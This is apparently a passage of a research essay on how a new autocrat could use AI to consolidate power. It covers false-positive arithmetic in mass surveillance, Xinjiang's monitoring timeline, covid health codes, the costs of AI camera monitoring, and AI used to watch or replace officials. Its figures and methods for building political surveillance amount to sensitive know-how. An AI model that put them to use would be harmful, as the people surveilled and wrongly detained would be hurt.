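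One reason is that the system gave points for a successful career. An officer could get up to 0.6 points for high evaluations, 0.3 for early promotion, 0.7 for studying to join the general staff, 0.4 for serving as a senior commander's aide and 0.3 for a NATO posting. These add up to 2.3 points, enough to suspend an officer without any sign of a link to Gülen. The designers may have reasoned that the movement had helped its members get good jobs, but the rule would catch many capable officers who had earned theirs.

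Better software could choose more sensible criteria, but a harder problem is that when a system searches a whole population for a small group, even a low error rate can produce far more mistakes than successes. Suppose 50,000 of a country's 50 million adults are organizing resistance, and a test catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The ruler's list would contain 45,000 organizers and 499,500 false positives (people wrongly marked as opponents), so only about 8 percent of it would be right. The false positives outnumber the organizers because the population has 999 other people for every organizer.

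The ruler can demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone. This table adds two stricter settings, with error rates chosen for illustration:

| Setting | Organizers caught | False positives | Share of list that is right | Organizers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 45,000 | 499,500 | 8% | 5,000 |
| Catches 75%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 37,500 | 49,950 | 43% | 12,500 |
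| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 25,000 | 4,995 | 83% | 25,000 |

The highest threshold gives a list short enough for police to work through, but it misses half the organizers. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the choice of threshold the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A low threshold flags many innocent people, whose treatment causes anger and whose files make the real threats harder to find, while a high one leaves opponents free and gives the ruler a false sense of calm. They think governments tend to swing between the two, lowering the threshold at sensitive moments and raising it abruptly after a backlash.

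The main example is China's health codes, the colours on people's phones that determined who could travel or go out during the pandemic. People received red codes in error, and in 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to keep bank customers from travelling to a protest. Demonstrations spread to several cities that November, and the government dropped most of its pandemic controls on 7 December. The example shows that a government can retreat quickly, but it is weaker evidence about false positives, because lockdowns had also made life miserable for people with green codes.

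A more accurate test would make the dilemma less severe, even if better AI can't remove it, as Anastasopoulos and Lian argue. They also say that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach", which may be true, but a ruler doesn't need a perfect one. A second test could help a great deal. Suppose another system with the same error rates examines all 544,500 people on the first list. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first system's, 40,500 organizers and 4,995 others remain, so 89 percent of the people still listed are organizers.

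Human analysts who spent an hour on each file would need about 270 working years for that second look. Anastasopoulos and Lian rightly call human checking a bottleneck, but AI that could weigh evidence as well as an analyst would largely remove that bottleneck. This may be the largest change AI makes to the process.

The assumption that the two tests make unrelated mistakes is weak. If half the innocent people on the first list have something in their records that misleads the second test every time, about 252,000 innocent people stay on the list, and only 14 percent of the names left are correct. Adding more systems that rely on the same connection data would not clear a person whose phone had been redirected to ByLock. Getting independent evidence may require a search or an interview, and both take time.

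False positives are also less of a problem when the ruler searches a small group with a larger share of opponents. If 400 of 2,000 senior officers were hostile to the new regime, the original test would flag 360 of them and 16 of the others, so 96 percent of the people flagged would be hostile. This assumes that the test works as well on officers, who may hide their opinions better than most people do. A new ruler worries first about commanders, judges and senior officials, who can be found by job title. Organizers among the general public may matter more later.

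### Acting on the list

Records can lead to an arrest quickly when the authorities already have a name. On 31 October 2021 Myanmar's junta asked Telenor for the call records of Zeya Thaw, a rapper and former lawmaker. Soldiers arrested him on 18 November, and the junta executed him the following July. Another activist, Aung Thu, was close to release from custody when the junta requested his data on 22 September 2021. The authorities rearrested him at the prison gate on 17 October. The Open Society Justice Initiative thinks the phone data probably helped to convict him, but doesn't show that either man would have escaped arrest without the data.

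Stopping strangers takes more effort. At one Myanmar checkpoint, a policeman with a tablet checked only young passengers from regions where the resistance was strong, because checking the whole bus would have taken too long. Even so, police in Mandalay Region reported 1,657 arrests through the system between 7 March and 21 May 2025, roughly 22 a day. They included people wanted for ordinary crimes and alleged deserters as well as suspected opponents. By 2026 the military was also using the system for targeted arrests in cities, according to *State repression increases under the Myanmar military's new leadership*, a report by the conflict-monitoring organization ACLED. The civil war continued, and the database can't do much about armed groups that control the roads.

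The Afghan evidence is harder to interpret. Taliban fighters held a former military commander for 12 days in November 2021 and scanned his irises with a captured American device, which found no match. One judge said fighters had looked for her at her mother's house, an address she believed was recorded only in the Supreme Court's payroll system. Human Rights Watch concluded that the Taliban may have used the data in some cases. By then the UN had received credible allegations that the Taliban had killed at least 130 former members of the security forces or their relatives. Neighbours and informers could have led the fighters to many of these people without any database.

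A ruler might respond to the calibration dilemma by arguing that wrong arrests are useful because they make everyone afraid. Anastasopoulos and Lian partly agree, writing that people who believe a government sees everything will censor themselves even when nobody is watching. The base-rate example also supports this argument. Although 92 percent of the people on the first list are innocent, an organizer has a 90 percent chance of being on it and anyone else has a 1 percent chance, so staying out of politics still protects people very well.

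But people can't see those probabilities. In a town of 10,000 adults, the police would arrest nine organizers and about a hundred other people. The neighbours might well conclude that the arrests were random and that obedience was no protection. False positives help the ruler if the fear they cause lowers the reversal rate by more than the anger raises it. Fear probably works faster than anger, which helps a ruler who only has to get through a short consolidation period. False positives inside the security forces are more dangerous to the ruler from the start, because the people they anger have weapons and the ruler needs their help.

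A ruler who does care about mistakes could have people check each case, but the checks can become a formality. Sania and colleagues discuss Lavender, a system with an error rate of about 10 percent that the Israeli military used to recommend targets in Gaza. The military stated that analysts checked whether each target met legal and internal rules. Investigative reports said that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was male. At that speed, one person could check the list of 544,500 in about a year and a half of working days. In Amsterdam, by contrast, officials abandoned a system for detecting welfare fraud after audits found it was biased.

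Outside courts can also correct mistakes, but slowly. In September 2023, the European Court of Human Rights found in *Grand Chamber judgment Yuksel Yalcinkaya v. Turkiye* (2023) that Turkey's treatment of ByLock evidence had led to systemic violations. About 8,500 similar complaints were waiting, and the Turkish authorities had identified around 100,000 users. In a later judgment on 239 applications, the court found that Turkish courts had made the same error of treating use of the app as enough, in principle, to convict someone of belonging to an armed terrorist organization. In December 2025 it ruled against Turkey in 2,440 more cases, by the count in MLSA's *ECHR finds rights violations in 2,440 ByLock cases*. On 5 May 2026, almost ten years after the council issued its list of judges, the court again found in *Grand Chamber judgement concerning Türkiye* (2026) that Turkey had punished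 someone without a proper basis in law, this time a man named Yasak.

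## How fast mass monitoring can be built

Old records can't reveal new organizing, so a ruler needs daily monitoring of most of the population. The invented example of a critical path allowed 18 months to build this. China's government was faster in Xinjiang, a north-western region of about 23 million people, where its main targets were the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of nearly 11 million. Ten months after a new party secretary took over there, officials were receiving more than 3,000 names a day of people deemed suspicious, and sending most of those people to camps.

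### Xinjiang from August 2016 to November 2017

The new party secretary, Chen Quanguo, had run Tibet for the previous five years. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, who study China's ethnic policy, traced his methods from Tibet to Xinjiang in the Jamestown Foundation's *Chen Quanguo*, mostly by counting police job advertisements. In Tibet, Chen put small "convenience police stations" on street corners, no more than 500 metres apart in the capital, and advertised 12,313 police jobs in five years. In Xinjiang, he advertised 90,866 security jobs in one year.

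Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018) describes a software system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gave the police lists of people to investigate. Officials were supposed to act on the lists the same day. The platform combined feeds from cameras, checkpoints and devices that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones with records of people's vehicles, health, bank accounts and legal history. Officials added what they saw on home visits, such as an unexplained number of books.

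| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | A state-owned military contractor announces that it has won the contract for a big-data platform |
| August 2016 | Chen takes over, and police begin posting procurement notices for the platform |
| September 2016 | Police invite bids for DNA sequencers |
| January 2017 | A news report mentions 7,300 street police stations |
| February 2017 | The regional government authorizes a register of residents' biometrics |
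| June 2017 | The platform flags about 24,000 people in one week in southern Xinjiang |
| July 2017 | Advertised security jobs reach 90,866 in twelve months |
| July to October 2017 | Clinics run a regional programme of check-ups, which also serves to collect DNA |
| November 2017 | Officials issue a secret manual for running the camps |

The start of the detentions is harder to date. In 2018, Human Rights Watch estimated that officials had sent tens of thousands of people to "political education" camps since about April 2016, before Chen arrived. Its later report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, dates the mass detentions from late 2016 and cites estimates of up to a million people in the camps. Zenz told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists that the whole campaign started in 2017.

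The June figures come from the China Cables, a set of secret documents that ICIJ published in 2019. The Chinese government called them "pure fabrication". James Mulvenon, an expert in authenticating classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that the documents matched every official template he had seen.

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers the week of 19 to 25 June 2017 in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. The platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons". Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 percent, to "education and training", which meant the camps. They formally detained 706 on criminal charges and put 2,096 under surveillance. They couldn't yet detain another 5,508. The prefecture figures for people sent to the camps match the stated total, but those for people flagged add up to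 24,612 in the English translation, 200 more than the stated total, so there is an error somewhere.

### Where the time went

A monitoring system needs hardware, data, software and labour, and in Xinjiang the hardware went up quickly. Five months after Chen's arrival there were about 7,300 street police stations. Zenz and Leibold put the later total at around 7,500, or about one for every 3,100 residents. Better AI would have done little to speed up construction, at least until robots could do the work. A country that already had cameras and checkpoints could skip much of that construction.

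Collecting biometrics took longer. The register was to hold photographs, fingerprints, iris scans, blood types and DNA from everyone aged 12 to 65, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2017). Officials collected some of these during home visits, while clinics took the blood at free check-ups, which 18.8 million people attended in 2017. One county took from mid-June to the end of November to finish. AI can't speed this up much either, because somebody has to be in the room with each person.

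But the platform was flagging thousands of people a day in June, before that summer's check-ups had begun. Xinjiang's officials could therefore start detaining people in large numbers with identity card numbers, phone records and staff who could knock on doors, without the full biometric register. A ruler who wanted to move quickly could collect DNA later or not at all.

The software took at most 15 months to build, from the contract announcement to the June bulletin. Parts of it may have worked sooner. In October 2016 the press described a data platform in one county of Kashgar prefecture that looked for unusual changes in daily life. A police researcher gave the example of someone who usually bought 5 kilos of fertilizer and suddenly bought 15. Police would visit, and if they found nothing wrong, they would lower the alert level.

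The monitoring platform used in Xinjiang was not very advanced. Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials used with it and hired a security company to reverse engineer the app. Much of the system appeared to run on simple rules. For instance, if a car's driver was not its registered owner, an officer should investigate. The system also treated it as suspicious if people used more electricity than normal or often avoided their own front door. With the AI coding tools of 2026, a small team could write rules like these in days. Connecting them to dozens of government databases would take longer, perhaps a few months. Still, much of the software work in Xinjiang happened at the same time as hiring and construction, so finishing it early might not have brought the mass detentions forward by much.

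The system relied most on labour. About 95 percent of the advertised jobs were for assistant police, contract staff with little training. Recruiters filled only 70 percent of the posts in a sample of 21 recruitment rounds, and the rate fell from 86 percent in 2016 to 63 percent in 2017. If 70 percent held across the region, about 64,000 people took the jobs, and at the average advertised pay of 4,700 yuan a month they cost about 3.6 billion yuan a year. Since 2014 the authorities had also sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit people at home, some families every day and others every two months.

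AI could have done a good part of this work. The app prompted officials to record people's height, blood type, car, bank account, relatives and reasons for travelling. Much of that information is already in databases, and automated phone calls could collect some of the rest. Human Rights Watch expected the authorities to automate more of the collection.

Following up the alerts is harder to automate, although it may need fewer people than expected. If every name in the June bulletin took two officials half a day, including the paperwork, the week's 24,412 names would keep about 4,900 officials busy full time, a small part of the new workforce. Arresting and guarding people needs far more officials. At the June rate, the camps would have had to take in more than 150,000 people in ten weeks.

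Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) examines a leaked list of over 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, which suggests that the platform picked people out and officials then evaluated them before sending them to the camps. In the June bulletin, officials said that so many cases had stalled because some people had moved away or registered their phones in false names, and others were using the identity papers of the dead. AI that compares records could probably resolve many of those cases. Officials also found public employees and university students "difficult to handle", which sounds more like a political problem. The bulletin's remedy was more labour, with local officials and groups of ten households going from door to door.

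### A state already in control

Chen had advantages that a new ruler would lack. The Communist Party had governed Xinjiang since 1949, and nobody there could remove it. He also built on his predecessors' work. In testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2018), Zenz divided the growth of policing in Xinjiang since 2003 into five stages, with Chen's expansion as the last. The authorities had advertised nearly 40,000 security jobs between the riots of 2009 and July 2016. The home visits were already in place, as was "grid" policing, which divides a town into small zones and assigns staff to watch each one.

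Chen also had earlier experience in Tibet. Zenz and Leibold write that he did in one year in Xinjiang what had taken him five there. If a second attempt goes that much faster, a new ruler who bought a finished system from another country would save time too, with or without better AI.

Xinjiang also has less than 2 percent of China's population, so the rest of the country could supply money and equipment. Anyone who tried to build the same system across an entire country would have no larger state to draw on. The staff obeyed partly out of fear. The app scored officials on how well they did their tasks, and the authorities detained officials they suspected of disloyalty during the campaign. A ruler who isn't yet sure of the police can't count on that fear.

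Heavy monitoring also turns people against the government. Checkpoints nearly doubled travel times, and businesses had to pay for guards and metal detectors. Zenz and Leibold's interviewees said that the Han, the ethnic majority the system was supposed to protect, disliked or even hated Chen, and that many wanted to leave. Beijing could withstand that resentment, but a new ruler who still needed the support of shopkeepers and civil servants might not survive it.

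Ten months may therefore be too low or too high an estimate for other cases. A new ruler with 2016 technology would probably have needed longer, because so much was already in place in Xinjiang. A ruler who could use equipment that people already own might need much less time.

### A rollout on phones people already had

The second kind of rollout can happen within weeks, as it did in China when local governments introduced covid health codes in early 2020. Hangzhou launched its code through the payment app Alipay on 11 February. By 1 March, 19 days later, 200 cities were using the system, according to the company that runs Alipay. Nineteen days is about a sixteenth of the time between Chen's arrival and the June bulletin.

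Almost everything the codes needed already existed. People had the phones and the app, the app was already linked to their identities, and guards already stood at the gates of housing compounds and stations. Software engineers still had to write a questionnaire and the rules that turned answers and records into a colour. Coverage was patchier than the number of cities suggests, because at first a code from one place didn't always work in another.

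The public had reasons to cooperate that a usurper couldn't rely on, since many people were frightened of the virus and wanted the codes to work. But even those who didn't care had to carry a phone, because without a green code they might not get into a shop or onto a train. The most useful lesson for a ruler is probably that requiring a code for daily life makes it very hard for opponents to avoid tracking by leaving their phones at home.

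A health code is also a much simpler system than political monitoring, because it used records of where people had been and didn't have to work out what they believed. It could restrict a person quickly but could not detect a conspiracy. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that during the November 2022 protests against the covid rules, a surveillance system tuned to identify individuals struggled to contain a crowd with a shared grievance.

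### Could a ruler switch monitoring on at once?

In a country with cameras on most streets, a phone in almost every pocket and its records in the cloud, a new ruler could now set up the analysis part of mass monitoring almost immediately. In 2017, a programmer had to decide in advance what the Xinjiang platform should look for and write a rule for it. In 2026, an operator can ask an AI model in ordinary language to search video for, say, groups of more than ten people outside a barracks. The operator can search messages in most major languages the same way, and can change the instruction the same afternoon.

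Cost is unlikely to stop a government from building mass monitoring. In a country with 10 million cameras, watching every camera around the clock would take 1.5 million people working in three shifts, if each person could watch 20 screens. An AI model that checks one frame from each camera every ten seconds would process about 86 billion frames a day. At a hundredth of a cent per frame, that would cost about $8.6 million a day, or $3 billion a year. A cheap filter that discards the 99 percent of frames in which nothing has changed would reduce this to about $32 million a year, plus the cost of the filter. The price per frame and the share discarded are assumptions, but even if they are ten times too optimistic, a medium-sized state could afford the system.

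Getting the pictures to the model is slower. Many cameras belong to shops and households, and many store their recordings on site, so someone has to connect them or collect the recordings. Phone companies and cloud providers hold far more data in one place, so a ruler would start there, if their engineers cooperated. End-to-end encryption keeps the content of many messages from the companies that carry them, but a ruler could treat the use of encrypted apps as suspicious, as officials in Xinjiang did. Their list of 51 suspicious internet tools included WhatsApp.

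Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI is good at confirming the identity of a known suspect but bad at sifting millions of ordinary people for unknown threats. This seems right for faces and movements, where searching for rare opponents still produces false positives. The distinction is less convincing for text, because a model can read messages, and a message proposing a strike is much better evidence than a record of the sender walking past a union office.

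They also point out that the officials who supply data to such systems have reasons to distort it. Local officials underreport trouble when leaders want stability and exaggerate it when leaders want vigilance. Better AI might help the ruler more here than they allow, because a model working directly from camera feeds and phone records depends much less on what a county official chooses to report.

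A ruler who already controls the phone companies might be able to search past messages and movements on the first day and get continuous alerts for the capital within a few weeks. National coverage would probably take months. These estimates are guesses, but they are well short of the 18 months in the invented example. Alerts are useful only if someone acts on them, and Xinjiang needed police every few hundred metres to do that on the same day. The slow part of monitoring is therefore mostly securing enough reliable police, which is a separate task.

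### Whether monitoring reduces unrest

A monitoring system could be quick to build and still do little to keep a ruler in power. Xinjiang is weaker evidence that monitoring works than it looks, because the lull in major attacks there began under Chen's predecessor and so can't be entirely Chen's doing. Zenz and Leibold found no major violent incident after the street police stations appeared, and the Chinese government has credited its policies with ending terrorism in the region. But the last major attack Zenz and Leibold list, at a coal mine, took place in September 2015, almost a year before Chen arrived.

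The best statistical evidence concerns China as a whole. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with the facial recognition contracts found among nearly three million government procurement contracts. Police bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after local unrest. This suggests that a local police force could sign a contract within months, although installing the system would take longer.

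The researchers used the weather to test whether the purchases reduced unrest. Simply comparing places with and without facial recognition would have been misleading, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Police can't control the weather, and some conditions make protest more likely on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. The researchers used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest. They then tested whether the same favourable weather produced less unrest in places where police had already bought more AI.

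An increase of one standard deviation in a prefecture's past police purchases of AI (a large but not extreme difference between places) cut the effect of the weather on protests by about a quarter. When police had also bought surveillance cameras, the paper puts the reduction at a half, though its coefficients imply slightly more. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by schools, banks and hospitals made no difference either, which counts against the explanation that well-run places both buy technology and have fewer protests. A year after buying AI, police forces also hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. This is some evidence that AI can replace part of the labour that Xinjiang relied on.

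The purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so something else about those places could explain part of the result. The main estimate is barely statistically significant in the simplest version of the test, though it becomes firmer with more controls. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's stability rests mainly on AI. All of this also happened under a government that had been secure for decades.

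The study also measures street unrest, but popular uprisings account for only about a tenth of the falls from power in Svolik's count. Suppose a ruler faces a reversal rate of 0.3 a year, with a tenth of it from uprisings. If monitoring halved the risk from uprisings and changed nothing else, the chance of removal over five years would fall from 78 percent to 76 percent. The benefit could be larger, because protests sometimes persuade a ruler's colleagues to act, as the strikes in Ghana probably did. Monitoring the phones of officers might prevent coups directly, but evidence on facial recognition in the streets does little to show whether it would.

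Monitoring can also fail on a large scale, as it did in Iran. After the protests of 2022, the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the rules on head coverings, but many women went on breaking them. In January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people. It still had forces willing to shoot, which a new ruler might not have.

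Monitoring could matter most before anyone protests. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2020) built a game-theoretic model of what they call preventive repression, meaning action to stop opponents from becoming a threat. In the model, technology makes it easier for opponents to mobilize and easier for the government to prevent them from doing so. They conclude that, overall, technology may well strengthen the government.

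This can happen even if both sides gain, because they can react to each other differently. A government has more reason to spend money on prevention when its opponents become better at organizing, while some opponents decide that organizing isn't worth the risk when the government becomes better at prevention. Improvement on both sides can therefore produce more prevention and less organizing. The strength of this effect depends on numbers that a model can't supply.

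In *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022), a summary for Political Violence at a Glance, Dragu and Lupu argue that people who study repression pay too much attention to killings and torture, which governments tend to use once activists have already mobilized. If a government prevents mobilization, there may be little violence to see. But their model assumes that the government has its digital tools from the start. A ruler in the first weeks after a seizure of power is still setting up the surveillance system, and opponents who understand the model would have good reason to mobilize before it is finished.

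## Replacing officials who might not cooperate

A ruler who is still setting up surveillance needs officials to hand over the data, sign the contracts and keep paying the police. Officials can let the ruler's orders fail, often in ways that nobody can prove were deliberate. The invented example of a critical path allowed 24 months to secure the administration, more than for anything except the security forces.

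### How officials slow a ruler down

Officials who openly refuse orders tend to lose their jobs, as did the electoral commissioner who objected to Acheampong's plans for counting votes, so delay is safer. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes how American civil servants put off carrying out instructions, misread guidance and quietly resist. Rozenshtein, a law professor who was once a junior lawyer in the Justice Department, adds that some don't know what the president wants. To a leader, these behaviors all look much the same. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and find that nothing happened.

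Officials can also leak. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) points out that the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib became public because people inside the government spoke up. A leak can hurt a new ruler by exposing abuse. It can also show other officials that someone inside is willing to resist, which is the kind of knowledge Singh's officers lacked about one another.

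Officials also have discretion over which cases to pursue, because no government can enforce every rule against everyone. An inspector ordered to shut down unlicensed newspapers can start with those that have the fewest readers.

O'Keefe and colleagues note that officials who break the law for one president may face prosecution under the next. For officials serving a usurper, that risk depends on how long the usurper seems likely to last. A tax official who freezes an opposition party's accounts might end up in court if the ruler falls, while one who delays for a few months by pretending to lose the file risks little. Officials therefore have most reason to stall when the ruler is weakest, and their stalling helps keep the ruler weak. An AI system lacks this reason to stall because it has no career to lose and can't be sent to prison. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that, unless the law requires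 otherwise, developers will build government AI to obey and to keep secrets.

### Loyalty against competence

A ruler can try to fill the offices with trusted people, but people who are both loyal and competent are hard to find. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky writes in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) that more capable subordinates are harder to trust, because a general who wins wars is also well placed to lead a coup. Dictators have usually preferred loyal but mediocre officials, so their states make poor decisions and cope badly with crises. Scholars of autocracy call this the loyalty-competence trade-off.

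The trade-off between loyalty and skill would exist even if skilled people were no less loyal than anyone else. Suppose a ruler has to fill 50 senior posts from 1,000 candidates, of whom 100 could do the work well and 100 are reliably loyal. If the two qualities are unrelated, only about ten candidates have both, so the ruler must fill the remaining posts, roughly 40, with people who lack at least one.

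Dismissing many officials at once makes this worse. The ruler has to find more replacements from the same small pool, and the newcomers have fewer experienced colleagues to ask. Much of the knowledge that keeps an office running is also unwritten, such as which supplier always delivers late or which figures a province tends to make up. So a mass dismissal normally makes a state worse at everything it does, including hunting for the ruler's opponents.

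The Nazi government carried out a large purge of the German civil service quickly in 1933, without computers. Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January, and the Enabling Act of 24 March let the cabinet make laws without parliament. On 7 April, the cabinet issued the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service, which allowed ministries to dismiss officials they considered politically unreliable and required them to retire those of Jewish descent. President Hindenburg obtained exemptions for some groups, including men who had fought at the front in the First World War. Officials filled in questionnaires about their ancestry, and ministries originally had until 30 September to issue the political and racial dismissals.

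Historians commonly estimate that 1 to 2 percent of civil servants lost their jobs under the law. The purge affected a much larger share of senior staff. In Prussia, by far the largest state, the authorities dismissed, retired or demoted more than a quarter of senior administrators. University teachers were civil servants too, and more than a thousand lost their posts within a few years. Göttingen, then one of the world's leading centres for mathematics, lost Emmy Noether and Richard Courant and never regained its position.

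Even so, the ministries kept working, because most officials adapted. Many were conservatives who had never much liked the republic. So many Germans, including civil servants, applied to join the Nazi Party that spring that it stopped admitting most new members on 1 May. A ruler with that kind of support can secure a civil service in months without AI, so AI would save less time. AI would help more where officials are hostile, or where a government removes people whose work it still needs, as Turkey did with its judges in 2016.

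### Watching officials

Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI gives autocrats two ways to avoid the trade-off. Autocrats can watch their officials more closely, which makes it safer to employ capable people, or have AI do the officials' work.

The main example of AI that watches officials is Zero Trust, an anti-corruption system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences built with the Communist Party's internal control bodies. Stephen Chen described it in the South China Morning Post article *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*. The system could compare records from more than 150 protected databases and map officials' connections to relatives and friends. If an official's savings jumped, or a cousin bid for a government contract, it calculated the chance of corruption and alerted the authorities if that chance exceeded a set threshold.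 Human inspectors then checked the case.

From 2012 to early 2019, the system caught 8,721 officials. Most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. Party bodies had tried it in only 30 counties and cities, mostly poor and remote ones, because they wanted to avoid large-scale resistance from powerful bureaucrats. Even so, an official in one county said nobody was willing to provide the data, though people usually gave in after "a bit of pressure". Others argued that no law authorized a machine to search sensitive databases. By the time of Chen's article, several local governments had switched the system off, and the researchers saw little or no hope of a national rollout.

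Gunitsky thinks Zero Trust was probably too effective for the liking of the officials it monitored. The available figures don't suggest that it caught far more people than ordinary inspectors would have. Over roughly the same years, the party disciplined an estimated 1.4 million members and government employees across the country. Zero Trust covered about 1 percent of the country's administrative area and accounted for about 0.6 percent of that total. This comparison is rough because counties differ in population and the two counts may cover different offences.

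Local officials switched the system off even though Xi Jinping was one of the most secure rulers in the world at the time. A ruler in the first months after seizing power would have less authority to overcome the same objections, and would need the same officials for more urgent work. But the setback in China was temporary. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) describes a new campaign that uses tools such as the language model DeepSeek. In January 2025, inspectors in Zhejiang province detained a manager of state assets after AI flagged suspicious bidding on public projects, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*.

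Corruption is also easier to detect than disloyalty, because bribes leave a trail of money and property, while an official who stalls may leave no evidence except delays. AI could compare offices and find one that takes nine days to issue permits that others issue in three. If a whole ministry slowed down, the ruler would have to compare it with its own record from before the seizure, and every official could still blame the confusion of the past few weeks. AI that reads internal messages might find better evidence, until officials started discussing such things in person.

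### The Emirati plan to hand over half the work

The most ambitious attempt to have AI do officials' work is in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that within two years the government would convert half of its sectors, services and operations to "agentic AI", systems that carry out tasks and make decisions on their own. In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he says the government will judge ministers partly by how fast they adopt it.

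| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| April | The prime minister announces the target |
| May | The cabinet approves a list of services for the first phase and a plan to train 80,000 federal employees |
| June | 600 employees attend a workshop on AI agents |
| August | More than 100 officials attend a workshop to start the part of the project that covers strategy and policy |
| November | The cabinet approves the overall strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, and 17 technology partners join |

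The entry for June comes from Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026), and the one for August from *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, reports that the first four federal AI agents began operating in May, in procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, but doesn't say how much of that work they do without staff. Mira, an assistant through which the public will request services, is due to start in March 2027 and to cover all government services by the end of that year.

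About seven of the 24 months had passed when the cabinet approved the strategy. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists the strategy's targets, such as halving the time that government operations take, but doesn't give the share of operations that agents already run. The April announcement doesn't define how to count half of a government's operations. Ministers who want a good assessment could start with the easiest services or relabel software they already have as agents.

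If the Emirates meet the deadline, automating half of the work will have taken them as long as the invented example allowed for securing officials without AI. And their circumstances are unusually favourable. The rulers are secure and rich, and they have spent twenty years putting services online, including a national digital identity. They also have the help of their staff, whom the plan is supposed to train rather than dismiss.

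A usurper in a hurry could skip the pilot projects and accept more mistakes, so automation could go faster than the Emirati schedule. A ruler who seized power after a government had automated itself would inherit its systems. But a ruler who still has to build them will probably need the current officials to explain their work, and those officials have a strong incentive to do so slowly.

### A model of the president in every office

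Rozenshtein argues that a president could use AI both to watch officials and to replace their judgement. In the lecture, Rozenshtein lists five ways AI could strengthen an American president. Four would extend what the president can do: more use of emergency powers, automated enforcement of every rule, a flood of government messages, and secret military systems too fast for Congress to oversee. The fifth would increase the president's control over the government itself. Rozenshtein says the main limit on presidents has always been practical, because one person can't supervise 400 agencies and nearly 3 million employees.

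To remove that limit, the White House could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would have to check their memos and decisions with the model, which would predict what the president wanted even on questions the president had never considered. Staff would regularly show the president a sample of the model's decisions and correct the model. Officials could keep their jobs but would lose most of their discretion. Rozenshtein thinks existing AI, or the AI of the next few years, is enough for this.

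In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with fellow law professor Alan Rozenshtein, Jack Goldsmith questioned whether a president has preferences stable enough for an AI to copy. One example was a second American strike on a suspected smuggling boat in September 2025. President Trump said he wouldn't have wanted it, while Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have approved as long as it caused no bad publicity. Goldsmith added that officials who deliberate can bring up facts the president didn't know. He also doubted that the US government was competent enough to build such a system within five years.

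Rozenshtein replied that the model only had to follow the president's wishes better than the current officials did, and that even a 10 percent more powerful executive would matter a great deal. That is a reasonable defence of the lecture, but 10 percent more control wouldn't make a usurper safe. Unstable preferences would be less of a problem for a new ruler, though, whose main wish in the first months is simply that nobody helps the opposition.

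The first legal objection concerns who may direct officials. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and the ruling probably extends to many other agencies. The Court left open whether the president can directly remove lower-ranking officers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. It has also never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures that agencies must follow before they act. Froomkin's *The Death of Administrative Law* (2023) argues that the Constitution is better read as creating a deliberative executive branch than one managed by the president, and that this reading supports such procedures. If courts accept this argument, an agency would struggle to justify a decision on the grounds that a model had predicted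 the president would like it.

*The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) raises further legal questions. Presidents can't delegate some duties, such as deciding whether to approve a bill. If AI agents in effect replaced cabinet members, courts would have to decide whether software can be an "Officer of the United States". The Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, would also limit what data the government could give the model.

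These objections could delay a president who still obeys the courts, as a president might for much of an executive coup. They would do little to stop someone who no longer obeys the courts, though they would give officials a respectable reason to refuse to cooperate.

### What AI has done in government so far

In the spring of 2025, AI helped the US government override its own grant-making process within weeks. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) wanted to end humanities grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). According to the court ruling quoted by Techdirt (2026), its staff gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asked whether each related "at all to DEI". They then combined the answers with recommendations from the grant agency's staff. In April the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million.

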